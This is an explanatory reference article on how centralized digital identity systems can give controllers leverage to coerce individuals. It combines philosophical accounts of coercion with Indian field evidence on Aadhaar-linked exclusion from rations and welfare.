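# Centralized digital identity as leverage for AI-enabled coercion

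## What is centralized digital identity, and when does it give someone leverage?

Digital identity systems let organisations establish electronically who a person is. An agency or company records facts such as a person's name and birth date, often with fingerprints or a photograph, and issues the person a number, card or app. Banks, clinics and government offices then check people against that record. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a count of some 161 countries with ID systems that use digital technology. India's Aadhaar, which links a twelve-digit number to a person's fingerprints and irises, covers about 1.2 billion people.

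In a centralized digital identity system, many services rely on one authority's electronic record to decide who a person is or whether the person's status is valid. This saves each service the cost of building its own checks and can give ID to people who lack usable papers. Aadhaar was the first ID of any kind for 8 percent of Indians, and 49 percent of respondents in a large survey had used it to access some service for the first time. But because the services share a record, whoever can change it can shut a person out of several of them in one step, and may be able to use that power to coerce the person. This leverage does not depend on AI, but AI might increase it, since software could take over some of the watching and threatening that used to need a large staff.

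### One record, three services

Nadia, a hypothetical person, has a bank account, a warehouse job and a monthly child benefit. Her bank, her employer and the welfare office all consult the same national record.

Nadia got into that record through identification, which engineers call identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the technical standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps. Nadia submits evidence and personal details. The provider works out which unique person she is, checks that the evidence is genuine and the details accurate, and opens an account for her. It then binds one or more authenticators to the account, such as a password or a phone that holds a cryptographic key. The body that creates the record is the issuer, and it can usually change or revoke the record later. The bank, the employer and the welfare office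 are relying services, because they act on whatever the issuer has entered.

When Nadia logs in to her bank, authentication checks that she is who she says she is. The software confirms that she controls an authenticator that belongs to her account. According to NIST, it must also confirm that the account is active. Nadia can therefore have the right phone, enter the right code and still fail because somebody has marked her account inactive in a database.

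The welfare office also needs to know whether she qualifies for child benefit. This is eligibility, which is separate from authentication. Muralidharan and colleagues split a welfare payment into a test of eligibility, a test of identity and an authorisation to pay, and point out that a stricter identity test does not improve the eligibility test. If a survey has wrongly classed a household as too rich for rations, scanning the family's fingerprints every month will not correct the error. Hayes de Kalaf and Fernandes, in *Digital Identity*, instead place eligibility inside a final stage called authorisation, in which enrolment in a database establishes that someone may use a service.

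The distinction matters for leverage because it gives a controller (anyone able to direct changes in the system, lawfully or not) two ways to act. The controller can deactivate Nadia's account, so that she cannot prove who she is. Or the controller can leave the account alone and change her status, for instance her permission to work. She can then still prove who she is, but the employer turns her away because she is listed as not permitted to work.

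Now suppose the issuer revokes the record, marking it as no longer valid. Nadia's bank login fails that evening. Her employer's next routine check finds no valid permission to work. The welfare office leaves her out of its payment run. Nobody at the three organisations has made a judgement about Nadia, and each clerk is following the rules.

Nadia's other papers may not help much. The World Bank's *Federated Ecosystems for Digital ID* (2022) defines an "authoritative source" as the repository people consider most reliable for a given fact about a person, so when two records conflict, the authoritative one counts as accurate. Her birth certificate and payslips are evidence, but the database record prevails until the issuer corrects it. A welfare clerk who has known her for ten years can serve her only if the office has a manual override, a procedure that lets staff help someone the electronic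 check has rejected.

### Central, federated and wallet systems

Some countries arrange digital identity differently. The World Bank sorts government-recognised digital ID into five types, based on the number of identity providers and how information travels between them, the user and the services that rely on the ID. The right-hand column below is an inference from those designs, assuming that services have no manual override.

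| Type | How it works | What one issuer can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Each service issues its own ID | That service only |
| Single provider | One body, often the national ID agency, serves many services | All services that use it |
| Provider market | Several providers make separate deals with services | Services that accept no other provider |
| Federation | Several providers work under shared rules, usually through an exchange | Little, or nearly everything, depending on whether the providers share one underlying register |
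| Decentralized (wallet) | Users keep credentials on a phone or card and present them directly | Whatever requires that issuer's credential |

India and Singapore are single-provider countries in this scheme. Estonia, Italy, Australia and the Nordic countries run federations.

The World Bank notes that some writers call an identity system "centralized" when every service runs its own ID, others when there is a single provider, and others whenever the system verifies people by querying a central server. An authority's leverage depends on how many services rely on its record, regardless of the system's technical design.

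A federation can be quite centralized by that test. Nadia might choose between a bank ID and a mobile-phone ID when she files her taxes, which protects her if one company locks her account by mistake. But in one of the two kinds of federation the World Bank describes, the other providers derive their credentials from an existing national ID. If the national agency removes Nadia from its register, she may lose her bank ID and phone ID too. How quickly she lost them would depend on how often the companies recheck her national ID.

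Digital wallets reduce what an issuer learns about Nadia when she shows a credential. The issuer signs the credential, Nadia stores it on her phone, and her employer verifies it against a public registry without contacting the issuer. European Union plans for a digital identity wallet follow this model, and NIST (2025) added user-controlled wallets to its guidelines as part of federation.

A wallet system still needs an issuer. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) defines an issuer as an organisation that generates a digital card and provides it to an individual. Nadia cannot issue her own work permit. The issuing agency can refuse her one, let her current one expire, or, if the employer consults a list of revoked permits, publish its serial number there. Even if cryptography hides much of how she uses the permit, it cannot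 make an employer accept one that the agency has withdrawn.

### How an optional ID becomes a required one

Leverage over Nadia depends on her needing the ID, and few governments require it everywhere at first. The Indian government launched Aadhaar in 2010 as a voluntary number. About a decade later, Muralidharan and colleagues searched ministry and state websites and found 183 central-government schemes that used it and 301 further uses by the states, from food rations and rural wages to horticulture and homeopathy. In 2018, India's Supreme Court had let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax but prohibited private companies from requiring it for services such as bank accounts. Some public and private bodies kept demanding it anyway, which the three economists call "Aadhaar-creep".

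This can happen without anyone planning it. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how networks come to depend on a few hubs. A service with many users is more useful to the next user, so newcomers join whatever is already popular. Once everyone is there, leaving makes sense only if others leave at the same time. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It began in the 1970s partly because European and American banks did not want to depend on a rival system from a single New York bank. Its use grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to open itself to more institutions, which led still more of them to depend on it.

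Something similar seems likely with identity, though the step from banks to citizens is an inference. A bank that accepts the national ID saves money on its own identity checks. Once most customers have the ID, the desk that handled paper documents looks wasteful, and the bank closes it. Customers then need the ID to use the bank, even though the law doesn't require them to have one. Some services could do without the ID. Muralidharan and colleagues observe that a hospital treating COVID patients can admit anyone who tests positive, because the decision doesn't depend on who the person was in the past. Someone who controls the ID cannot use it to deny people services that work this way.

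### When a cutoff counts as coercion

To be able to hurt someone is not yet to coerce them. Most modern discussion of the difference starts from an article that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives his conditions in simplified form. A coercer, P, coerces a target, Q, if and only if:

- P wants to keep Q from choosing some action;
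- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, P will respond to the action with something that makes it less attractive to Q than refraining;
- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q refrains;
- Q does so partly to make P's response less likely.

An official who tells Nadia that her record will lapse if she goes ahead with a complaint against the local police meets all six conditions, provided that she believes the threat and drops the complaint because of it. If she files it anyway, Nozick would say that the official only attempted coercion, and many philosophers agree. This rule is awkward for anyone studying what officials do with identity systems, because whether a threat counted as coercion would depend on how brave its target was.

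Telling a threat from an offer is harder, because a robber and a shopkeeper can both say "Do this or I will do that." The usual answer is that someone making a threat proposes to leave the other person worse off than a baseline, while someone making an offer does not. Nozick noted that the baseline can be either what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a human being. Nozick chooses the baseline that the slave would prefer.

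With identity records, a threat can easily look like an offer. Suppose that Nadia has been without a valid record for six months, and the official offers to restore it if she withdraws her complaint. Accepting would improve her current situation, but she was entitled to the record all along, so the official is still making the original threat. When an official offers to restore access on conditions, we should therefore first find out who removed it and whether they had the right to.

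Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) turned the moral baseline into a two-part test. First, the proposer must threaten to make the target worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating the target's rights. Second, the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition is the one administrators can change. If Nadia can still collect her wages and benefit through a paper process while a court reviews her case, she has a reasonable alternative, and the threat is not coercive under Wertheimer's test, however wrongful it was.

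Some people think coercion doesn't have to be wrongful. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this view with a police officer who tells an armed man to drop the gun or be shot. The threat is legitimate but, on this view, still coercive. That seems right as a description of what happens to the man. The view is also practical when the facts are in dispute, because one can establish that a cutoff was coercive before arguing about whether it was justified.

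Four things that could happen to Nadia therefore need separate names. If a worn fingerprint fails to match and she goes without her benefit, that is an exclusion error, because she was entitled to the benefit and nobody intended to harm her. If a court suspends her driving licence under a published law after a hearing, that is a lawful penalty. Lawful penalties do pressure people, and by the standard of the police officer they coerce, but she could have known the rule beforehand and can appeal the decision. If somebody intentionally alters her record so that she loses access to services, that is a deliberate cutoff, whatever the motive. It becomes a coercive cutoff when the person responsible uses it, or threatens it, to make her do something or stop doing something.

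These categories overlap in borderline cases. A parliament could pass a law that voids the ID of anyone who criticises the government, which would make voiding those IDs formally lawful. Wertheimer's moral baseline is useful in such cases because it refers to what Nadia has a right to, which a statute alone does not determine.

### A cutoff with no stated demand

Suppose instead that an official wants Nadia to leave the country but never tells her so. The official marks her record as invalid, expecting her to go once she has no wages, bank account or benefits. A real case raises the same difficulty. US officials recorded living immigrants as dead.

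The case does not meet the communication condition on Nozick's list for coercion. No claim reaches Nadia, so she has nothing to find credible, and she may well think that a computer has made a mistake. Reading an implied threat into the act, such as "as long as you stay, you will have no account", is a stretch if she does not know that anyone did it on purpose. Leaving also would not restore anything, and would only take her to a place where the record matters less.

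Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, revives an older idea that a powerful agent coerces by using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. Anderson argues that philosophers since Nozick have wrongly focused on the victim, treating coercion as pressure on the will and therefore studying threats. Threats are one method of coercion, but so are handcuffs, prison cells and, by extension, exile and denying someone the material means to live. In a footnote, Anderson names a "relatively new possible variety", the power to exclude people from banking and credit, which grows when a few institutions hold it, especially if they act together. On this account, the official coerced Nadia on the day of the change, whether or not she ever packs a bag.

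Anderson accepts that his view is somewhat untidy. Under it, one can no longer point to a single act that the coercer extracted, because disabling someone affects many things at once, and some uses of power count as coercion even though they changed nobody's mind. He also makes a distinction that applies well to identity systems. An official who keeps to the duties of the office does not personally coerce, although the state may be coercing through that office. But an official who uses the office's powers at personal discretion or for private ends is using them in a way suited to coercion.

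Which account is better probably depends on why one is asking. Kiener reports that some theorists doubt that a single concept of coercion applies in all contexts. If the question were whether to blame Nadia for crossing a border illegally after the cutoff, her state of mind would matter a great deal, and Nozick's conditions would be a sensible place to start. Here the question is what controllers do with their power. A silent cutoff therefore counts as coercive when there is good evidence that its purpose was to make the person act, in this case to leave. Such evidence might be a written instruction, a public statement of the aim, the choice of targets, or officials restoring the records of people who complied. Without such evidence, it counts only as a deliberate cutoff. Because motives are easy to deny, this rule will give some coercers the milder label, but the alternative is to guess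 at their motives.

### Hubs, chokepoints and individuals

Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way a position in a network can give someone the power to coerce others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as the ability of someone in a key position to bargain from strength with others who are tied into the network. It works through two effects. The panopticon effect is the ability to gather information from whatever passes through a hub, and is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub.

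Position gives a state either power only if the state also has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could oblige SWIFT both to hand over information and to cut others off, as long as they agreed among themselves. In internet communications, the United States could oblige companies to hand over data but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut off another country.

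The comparison also applies to identity systems, though this is an inference, since Farrell and Newman write about states. A police force may have a legal right to see the log of every office where Nadia used her ID, but no right to deactivate the ID. A registry clerk may have the right to deactivate it but not to see the log. The wallet design also separates the two effects, because the issuer loses most of the log but can still revoke the ID.

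A single person is usually more exposed to this kind of pressure than a state. A state can build a substitute, as Germany tried to do with wireless when Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, but Nadia cannot set up a second population register. A state can also often retaliate, and liberal theorists of globalization have long argued that mutual dependence restrains the stronger side for this reason. Farrell and Newman think this argument underrates the power of hubs even among states. It barely applies between an issuer and a single citizen, because the issuer loses nothing noticeable when she drops out. A person also has less time, since a household without wages or benefits may run short of food within days, while a country can run down its reserves for months.

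She has one advantage over a foreign government. She lives under the same legal order as the issuer, so she may be able to turn to courts, a data-protection authority or a member of parliament. Farrell and Newman argue that domestic institutions limit what a state can do with a hub, and European privacy law is one of their examples. They add that such limits can be hard to remove because people at home fear that the new powers "will be turned against them as well as foreign adversaries". A national ID database includes those people from the start.

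### A simple model of the threat

How much leverage this amounts to depends on a few quantities, and a small model shows how they interact. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers and no data behind it. A threat outweighs compliance when

D × L × T > C

D is how much refusing raises the chance of a cutoff. L is the loss per day while the cutoff lasts, T is the number of days until someone restores access or the person finds a workaround, and C is the loss from complying, in the same units as L.

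Suppose that refusing to withdraw her complaint raises Nadia's chance of a cutoff by 0.6, that she loses 50 for each day without access, and that restoring access takes 60 days. Refusing then adds 0.6 × 50 × 60 = 1,800 to her expected loss. If she values the complaint at 500, she withdraws it. But if her employer accepts a paper permit and the welfare office pays by hand, so that her daily loss falls to 10, and a clerk can restore the record in 5 days, refusing adds only 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30. She can then ignore the threat, even though the official has the same power over the database. Either improvement alone would have been enough, since the lower daily loss brings the figure down to 360 and the faster repair brings it down to 150, both below 500.

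D, the least obvious of the terms, is the difference between Nadia's chance of being cut off if she refuses and her chance if she complies. Anything that also cuts off people who comply therefore weakens the threat. Suppose random errors cut off a share e of everyone, and refusers face a further, independent 0.6 chance of a deliberate cutoff. Someone who complies is cut off with probability e, and someone who refuses with probability e + (1 − e) × 0.6, so D is (1 − e) × 0.6. With no errors, D is 0.6. With an error rate of one half, far more than anyone would tolerate for long, D is 0.3, and at the original 50 a day for 60 days the threat weighs 900 instead of 1,800.

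A system full of errors gives its controller less leverage over any one person, but it does more harm in total. At the same error rate, a person who obeys every instruction still expects to lose 0.5 × 50 × 60 = 1,500. A government that reduces errors without improving fallbacks or speeding up repairs therefore makes a coercive threat somewhat more effective.

D also depends on what the controller can find out. If an official cannot tell whether Nadia has withdrawn her complaint, he cannot punish refusal any more reliably than obedience, and D falls towards zero. The panopticon effect therefore strengthens the chokepoint effect, and cheaper monitoring could raise D. Nadia's beliefs affect D too. Anderson remarks that people who bluff rely on the record of others who carried out their threats, so a single well-known cutoff can raise D for thousands of people who have not been cut off themselves.

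The model leaves out a lot. Losses can change over time. If Nadia has savings, she may lose little in the first week, but by the fifth she may lose the flat. People also refuse threats on principle, which C can include only if we put a number on their principles. And C is hard to know in advance, because an official who has seen the threat work once has good reason to make another demand.

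## How often do identity checks shut out entitled people, and what reduces the errors?

Exclusion errors show what a household loses when it is denied access and how long the denial lasts. Economists have measured these errors on a large scale in India.

The best-studied case is the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, which sells rice and wheat through local ration shops at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. An eligible household may buy five kilograms a month for each member listed on its ration card. Dealers can profit by selling the subsidized grain on the open market instead. Economists call the difference between what the government ships and what households receive "leakage".

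In August 2016 the government of Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, began putting fingerprint machines in ration shops. The dealer entered a ration card number, and the machine displayed the household members who had an Aadhaar number linked to the card. The dealer selected the person at the counter, who placed a finger on the scanner. In most shops the machine compared the print with the central Aadhaar database on the spot. Before the machines arrived, any listed member could collect the food by showing the card, and neighbours sometimes collected it for each other.

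### The fingerprint experiment in Jharkhand

The state agreed to choose by lottery which of 132 sub-districts would get the machines first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) compared the 87 early sub-districts with the 45 late ones. The researchers surveyed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries once before the machines arrived and three times afterwards, and matched the answers to government records of grain shipments. The sample represents 15.1 million people. About six months in, 91 percent of households in the early areas said their shop used fingerprints, against 6 percent in the late areas.

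Households in the late areas received food worth an average of 463 rupees a month, and the machines changed this average by only about one rupee. Leakage stayed at roughly 20 percent.

The average does not show that some households lost their entire ration. The share of households receiving no food in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, though on its own this is weak evidence (p < 0.1, with a 95 percent interval from slightly below zero to about 5 points). The evidence is much stronger for the 23 percent of households whose ration cards had no Aadhaar number linked to them when the study began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and they lost an average of 49 rupees a month, about an eighth of what similar households received in the late areas. They were poorer and less educated than the other households. The three economists extend the 2.4-point estimate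 to districts outside the experiment and calculate that fingerprint checks alone cut off nearly 300,000 people.

For people who still got their food, the monthly cost of collecting it, including bus fares and lost time, rose by 17 percent, from 41 to 48 rupees. Wasted trips doubled, from about one every eight months to one every four.

The people most at risk failed the check before they used the scanner, because the database did not link them to their ration cards. The study found no sign that households fared worse where the signal was weak, though many critics had expected bad internet connections to be the main problem in remote villages.

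Fingerprint checks also made an existing problem worse. In the late areas, where shops still used paper, about 15 percent of households received nothing in a given month. Hardly any of these households were fictitious. Among those that never collected, only 1 percent said they had not tried because they did not need the food. National survey data also show more exclusion from other causes than from Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues, in their 2022 review, cite a 2019 survey in which 1.5 percent of respondents had lost rations because of an Aadhaar problem and 3.2 percent for some other reason. For the rural jobs programme, the figures were 1 percent and 31 percent. Such surveys depend on people knowing why the clerk turned them away, and they may often not know. The review also notes that even a 2 percent exclusion rate affects more than 20 million people in a country of India's size.

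### Why balancing the books excluded more people

In July 2017 Jharkhand took a second step, called reconciliation. Until then, the state had shipped each shop enough grain for everyone on its list, regardless of how much the dealer had handed out. With digital records now available, it began subtracting from each shipment the grain that the dealer should still have had in stock.

The problem arose because the state counted undistributed grain from the day each shop's machine arrived. Suppose that a dealer receives a full month's supply every month and hands out 85 percent of it. After eight months, the state's records show 8 × 15 = 120 percent of a month's supply in his storeroom, so the state ships him nothing in July. If he kept the grain, he can serve everyone in July, and the state sends the rest of what he needs in August. But if he sold it months ago, he has no grain to hand out in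 July.

Many dealers had apparently sold the grain they were supposed to have left over, or let it spoil. The fingerprint check could exclude only people whom the machine rejected, but reconciliation reduced the grain available, so even someone with a valid card and a matching fingerprint could get nothing. The share of households receiving nothing rose by 13 percentage points in the early areas, where dealers had to account for eleven months of balances, and by 4.3 points in the late areas, where they had to account for two.

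The statewide total depends on when the districts outside the experiment got their machines. Reconciliation cut off 1.7 million people in its first month if those districts resembled the early areas, or 1.2 million if they resembled the late ones. Adding the 300,000 from the fingerprint checks gives an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost their benefits at some point, a range that also appears in the 2025 journal version. Most of these people did not lose their food permanently.

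In the first month, the value of grain shipped to the early areas fell by 37 percent. About two-thirds of that drop came from reduced leakage, and the rest was food that households would otherwise have received. In the late areas, shipments fell by 19 percent, and households bore 22 percent of the drop. The state granted more and more exemptions, and over the four months that the policy lasted, the drop in the early areas was smaller, but households bore 49 percent of it. Some households also gave fingerprints for more grain than they took home. A dealer could truthfully tell them that if they refused, he would have less to give them the next month.

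Because reconciliation began everywhere at once, Muralidharan and colleagues could not use the lottery to estimate these figures. Instead, they projected the trend from the first half of 2017 forward and measured how far July to October departed from it. As a check, they looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, and found no comparable drop.

The economists also estimated what reconciliation would have done if the state had forgiven the old balances. The lottery had decided which shops got machines early, and those shops had larger balances on the books only because of that timing. Comparing them with the late shops gave an estimate for a shop that started at zero. Leakage would have fallen by about 77 percent, and households would have lost nothing. This assumes that having a machine for longer changed the effect of reconciliation only through the balances.

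### The dispute over what Jharkhand showed

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, three economists who had surveyed 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017, objected to how the researchers behind the experiment presented its results. Their own survey had led them to call fingerprint checks "pain without gain", and they welcomed the experiment's confirmation of this. But articles and tweets about the study told the public that leakage had gone down, which gave the impression that the experiment had shown this. It had not, because the fall came with reconciliation, which collapsed within four months.

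They also doubted that corruption had fallen. In their view, the state had recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and had made dealers and cardholders share the loss. They inferred from the study's own estimates that by the fourth month leakage was above its earlier trend while households were still getting less. They called the clean-slate estimate very speculative.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, conceded that they should have said that reconciliation was not randomized, but they defended their finding. They argued that shipments and leakage fell abruptly in July 2017, only for the reconciled goods, and by more in areas where the lottery had given dealers larger balances, and that nobody had suggested another cause. Dealers in the early areas also expected the going bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72 percent, which suggests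 that they thought their illicit income was ending. The researchers' critics also accepted the estimate of how many people reconciliation had excluded, which came from the same method.

In a last reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said that they wanted convincing evidence of a lasting reduction, experimental or not, and that the lack of an experiment had never been their main concern.

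Both sides seem right about different things. The drop in July 2017 was real and is hard to explain without reconciliation. But the household surveys stopped that November, so they cannot show whether a gentler version of reconciliation would have kept leakage down. Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018 and later settled balances every month or two, which is closer to what the study recommended. The two groups hardly disagree about exclusion, which is the more important question for anyone studying leverage.

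In one of the critics' examples, an imagined widow named Olasi has rough fingerprints that never scan. Before reconciliation, her dealer gave her rice anyway, since he lost nothing by it. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a scan came out of his next delivery. By auditing the dealer, the state removed the unofficial manual override Olasi had relied on, without changing any rule about her.

### Ration cards that the state deleted

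When a fingerprint check fails, a household wastes one visit or loses one month's food, but when the state deletes its ration card, the household is removed from the programme. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 cards in the ten study districts, or 6 percent of the total, three times the share it had removed in the previous two years. It deleted 36 percent of the cards with no Aadhaar link and 2 percent of those with one.

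The best-known evidence against officials' claim that they were removing fakes is a finding that 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the survey sample held 3,901 cards, of which the state had cancelled 213, and 26 of those 213 were fake. The remaining 187 make up 88 percent of the cancelled cards in the sample, which does not mean that 88 percent of households lost their cards. With only 213 cases, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 83 to 92 percent.

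"Genuine" here means that the household existed. Interviewers counted a card as fake only if they failed to find the household after at least two attempts and two neighbours confirmed that it did not exist. They did not recheck anyone's eligibility. The Wire reported that the households also qualified for subsidised food, which the survey did not establish. Drèze and colleagues think few were ineligible, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

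About 12 percent of the deleted cards were fake, compared with at most 3 percent of all cards, so the state's method found fakes at roughly four times the rate that random deletion would have. But because fakes were so rare, about seven in eight deleted cards still belonged to real families. Only a visit to the address could have shown whether a card was real or fake.

SabrangIndia's *Jharkand's Poor Struck Off Ration Cards, Pensioners List, declared 'Fake'* describes a full-page advertisement of 22 September 2017 in which the Jharkhand government listed its achievements. These included cancelling 1.164 million "fake" ration cards and saving 860 million rupees by cancelling 271,000 old-age pensions. The card total is doubtful, since the government gave figures that year ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The pension saving is not evidence of fraud, because cancelling a living person's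 pension saves as much as cancelling a fictitious person's.

Six days after the advertisement, an 11-year-old girl named Santoshi Kumari died in the state's Simdega district. Activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice and that her family could not get rations. The government blamed malaria. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it had no Aadhaar link. Drèze and colleagues say that the state did not tell such families that their cards had been cancelled, or why, and that by September 2020 it had still not published a list of the cancelled cards.

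Indian states are still cancelling ration cards on a large scale. A government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2022), the upper house of parliament, said states had cancelled about 42.8 million "bogus" cards since 2014. The Pioneer's *41.41 lakh fake ration cards deleted in 2025* reports another 4.14 million for 2025, including 1.34 million in the state of Haryana. These totals can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they combine duplicates, ineligible households and fakes, and they come from the governments that did the deleting.

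In 2025, officials in Jharkhand's East Singhbhum district were reviewing 164,237 "silent" ration cardholders, meaning people who had not used their cards for at least six months. By August, they had deleted 50,323 names, found 576 people eligible and were still checking 113,338, according to The Week's *Names of 50 000 'silent' ration card holders deleted* (2025). They had therefore kept about 1 percent of the people whose cases they had decided. This may be because long disuse is a much better sign that a cardholder has died or moved away than a missing Aadhaar link was in 2017, or because the checking was poor. Only an independent survey of the deleted names could settle which.

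Lack of use is a risky reason to delete a card, because an entitled person whose scans fail for six months has no recorded purchases, just like someone who has moved away. Muralidharan and colleagues recommended in 2022 that states delete a card only after a field visit and at least twelve straight months without use, and only if the card had been linked to Aadhaar in the first place.

India's central government officially agrees that no one should lose their food because of a technical failure. In one reply to the Parliament of India, ministers said they had advised states not to delete or refuse a genuine beneficiary merely for lacking an Aadhaar number or failing a fingerprint check. According to another reply, a dashboard flags doubtful households, and states remove or keep them only after checking in the field. The same reply lists advisories urging the state of Punjab to complete electronic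 identity checks on time. Local offices may find that pressure to meet these deadlines conflicts with the advice not to exclude genuine beneficiaries.

### Andhra Pradesh did it differently

A few years before Jharkhand's reform, the same three economists studied fingerprint checks in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state, and found almost entirely positive results. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) reports an experiment covering 158 sub-districts and 19 million people. A lottery determined which sub-districts first got "Smartcards", bank-linked cards that let people use their fingerprints to collect pensions and wages earned in the rural jobs programme.

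Workers in the early areas got their money ten days sooner and spent 21 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their earnings from the jobs programme rose by 24 percent while government spending stayed the same, so the extra money must have come from reduced leakage. The share of households that got any work from the programme rose by 7.4 percentage points. Over 90 percent of users of the new system preferred it.

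The study found no sign that vulnerable groups lost out. When households were ranked from worst-served to best-served, those in the early areas did at least as well at every rank as those in the late areas. This is strong evidence, but it compares whole distributions, so a few people could still have lost their payments if others near the bottom gained enough to take their place in the ranking.

Two years into the rollout, only about half of the payments in the early areas went to people with Smartcards. Once at least 40 percent of a village's beneficiaries had enrolled, a bank's local agents took over all payments there. The agents also paid people without cards and could pay cardholders whose fingerprints failed to match. Muralidharan and colleagues say that comparable overrides were unavailable in practice in Jharkhand.

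Overrides may have made the difference, but neither lottery decided who could use one. Each lottery compared early areas with late areas inside one state, under that state's rules. Any other difference between the states could also explain why their results differ.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Cash wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Where the check ran | Offline, on a card or in the machine | Mostly online, against the Aadhaar database |
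| Pace | About half of payments after two years | Over 90 percent of shops in about six months |
| Who handed over the benefit | New bank agents, stationed in the village | The existing ration dealers |
| If the check failed | Staff could pay anyway | A code by text message |
| Main aim, according to the researchers | Better service | Government savings |
| Governance ranking among 19 states | 3rd | 17th |

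The researchers attribute the different results mainly to the states' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted happier beneficiaries, so it went slowly and let staff make exceptions, while Jharkhand wanted savings. This judgement is reasonable and draws on long experience of both programmes, but the experiments did not test it. Drèze and colleagues think the technology better explains the difference, and suggest that smartcards would suit ration shops better than online Aadhaar checks. However, the Jharkhand study found that households did no worse in shops that checked online than in shops that worked offline, although the state had assigned those modes by connectivity rather than at random.

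A state could test overrides by letting dealers in half of its sub-districts, chosen by lottery, serve anyone they recognise and write down the reason, then comparing exclusion and leakage with the other half. The test has to measure leakage because an override that helps Olasi also lets a dishonest dealer record sales to people who never came. In Andhra Pradesh, leakage fell only among people who had received Smartcards. Paying people without a successful scan probably both protected the most vulnerable and let some of the old theft continue.

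### Why text-message codes failed

In Jharkhand, a beneficiary whose fingerprint failed three times could ask for a one-time password by text message instead. Few ration-card holders could use this option, because it required someone in the household to have a working phone at hand with the same number as on their Aadhaar record. Rural Jharkhand had 40 phone connections per 100 people in 2017, the lowest rate of the 19 major states.

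The code also seems not to have helped the households most likely to lose their food. The machine showed the dealer only people whose Aadhaar number was already linked to the card, so for a household with no link, the dealer had nobody to select and the process would have stopped before any code was sent. This is an inference from how the machines worked, but it fits the finding that losses fell mainly on unlinked households.

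Repairing the record could run into the same obstacle. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a poor widow in the state of Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and could not easily recover her number, because most recovery procedures needed a registered phone or email address and she had neither. A backup for an identity check is of little use if it depends on the same record or on a device that poor people are least likely to own.

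The fallbacks that seem to have worked in Andhra Pradesh were cruder ones, in which staff took fingerprints on paper or a trusted local official vouched for the person. In the state's Krishna district, village revenue officers could authorise a transaction when the technology failed. A survey of 556 beneficiaries there in 2018 and 2019 found that 2 percent had missed rations because of a technical failure, and that officials usually fixed the problem quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so copying its rules may not produce the same result elsewhere.

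### How a deliberate cutoff could pass for an error

The Indian figures give some idea of how much the controller of an identity system could threaten to withhold, and for how long. The average household in the Jharkhand sample was entitled to food worth 595 rupees a month, about 14 percent of the poverty line for a family of its size. Losing that food for a month would hurt, but most households would get through it. If several services shared one record, the controller could also cut off wages and a pension.

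How long people were shut out varied far more than how much they lost each month. In Rajasthan, 70 percent of the people who left a ration shop empty-handed after a failed check had to come back the next day. In Jharkhand, a household could collect a missed month's grain the following month, but not later. Reconciliation disrupted supplies for up to four months. When a card was deleted, the loss had no end date, and the owner might not learn of the deletion until the next trip to the shop. So someone who wanted to coerce people through such a system would gain little from making fingerprint checks fail now and then, and much more from deleting cards or convincingly threatening to.

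These studies don't show that anyone used ration cards in this way, but there is evidence that dealers have disguised deliberate refusals as technical failures. Drèze and colleagues note that some dealers in Jharkhand told cardholders that their authentication had failed when it had not. The likely motive was to keep the grain, which would make it theft rather than coercion. Cardholders could not easily check whether the failure was real. The machine could print a receipt and read the transaction aloud in Hindi, but dealers could turn the volume down, and customers often reported getting no receipt and hearing nothing.

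Frequent errors make this kind of lie easy to believe. The average shop in the study served 257 households. If 15 percent received nothing in an ordinary month, as in the late areas, about 39 households would go without. One more household, cut off because someone in the family had complained about a local official, would not stand out, and the family might blame the scanner. If only one household a year went without, the neighbours and the inspector would both ask why.

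Complaints are not a reliable guide to how often identity checks shut people out. In Andhra Pradesh, lower-level officials who could no longer skim wages passed on stories of malfunctions, and the state's leaders nearly scrapped a programme that was working. In Jharkhand, activists reported real exclusion, but many officials assumed they were exaggerating. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that governments phone a large random sample of beneficiaries and ask whether they got their food. When the researchers tried phone-based monitoring in Telangana, service improved.

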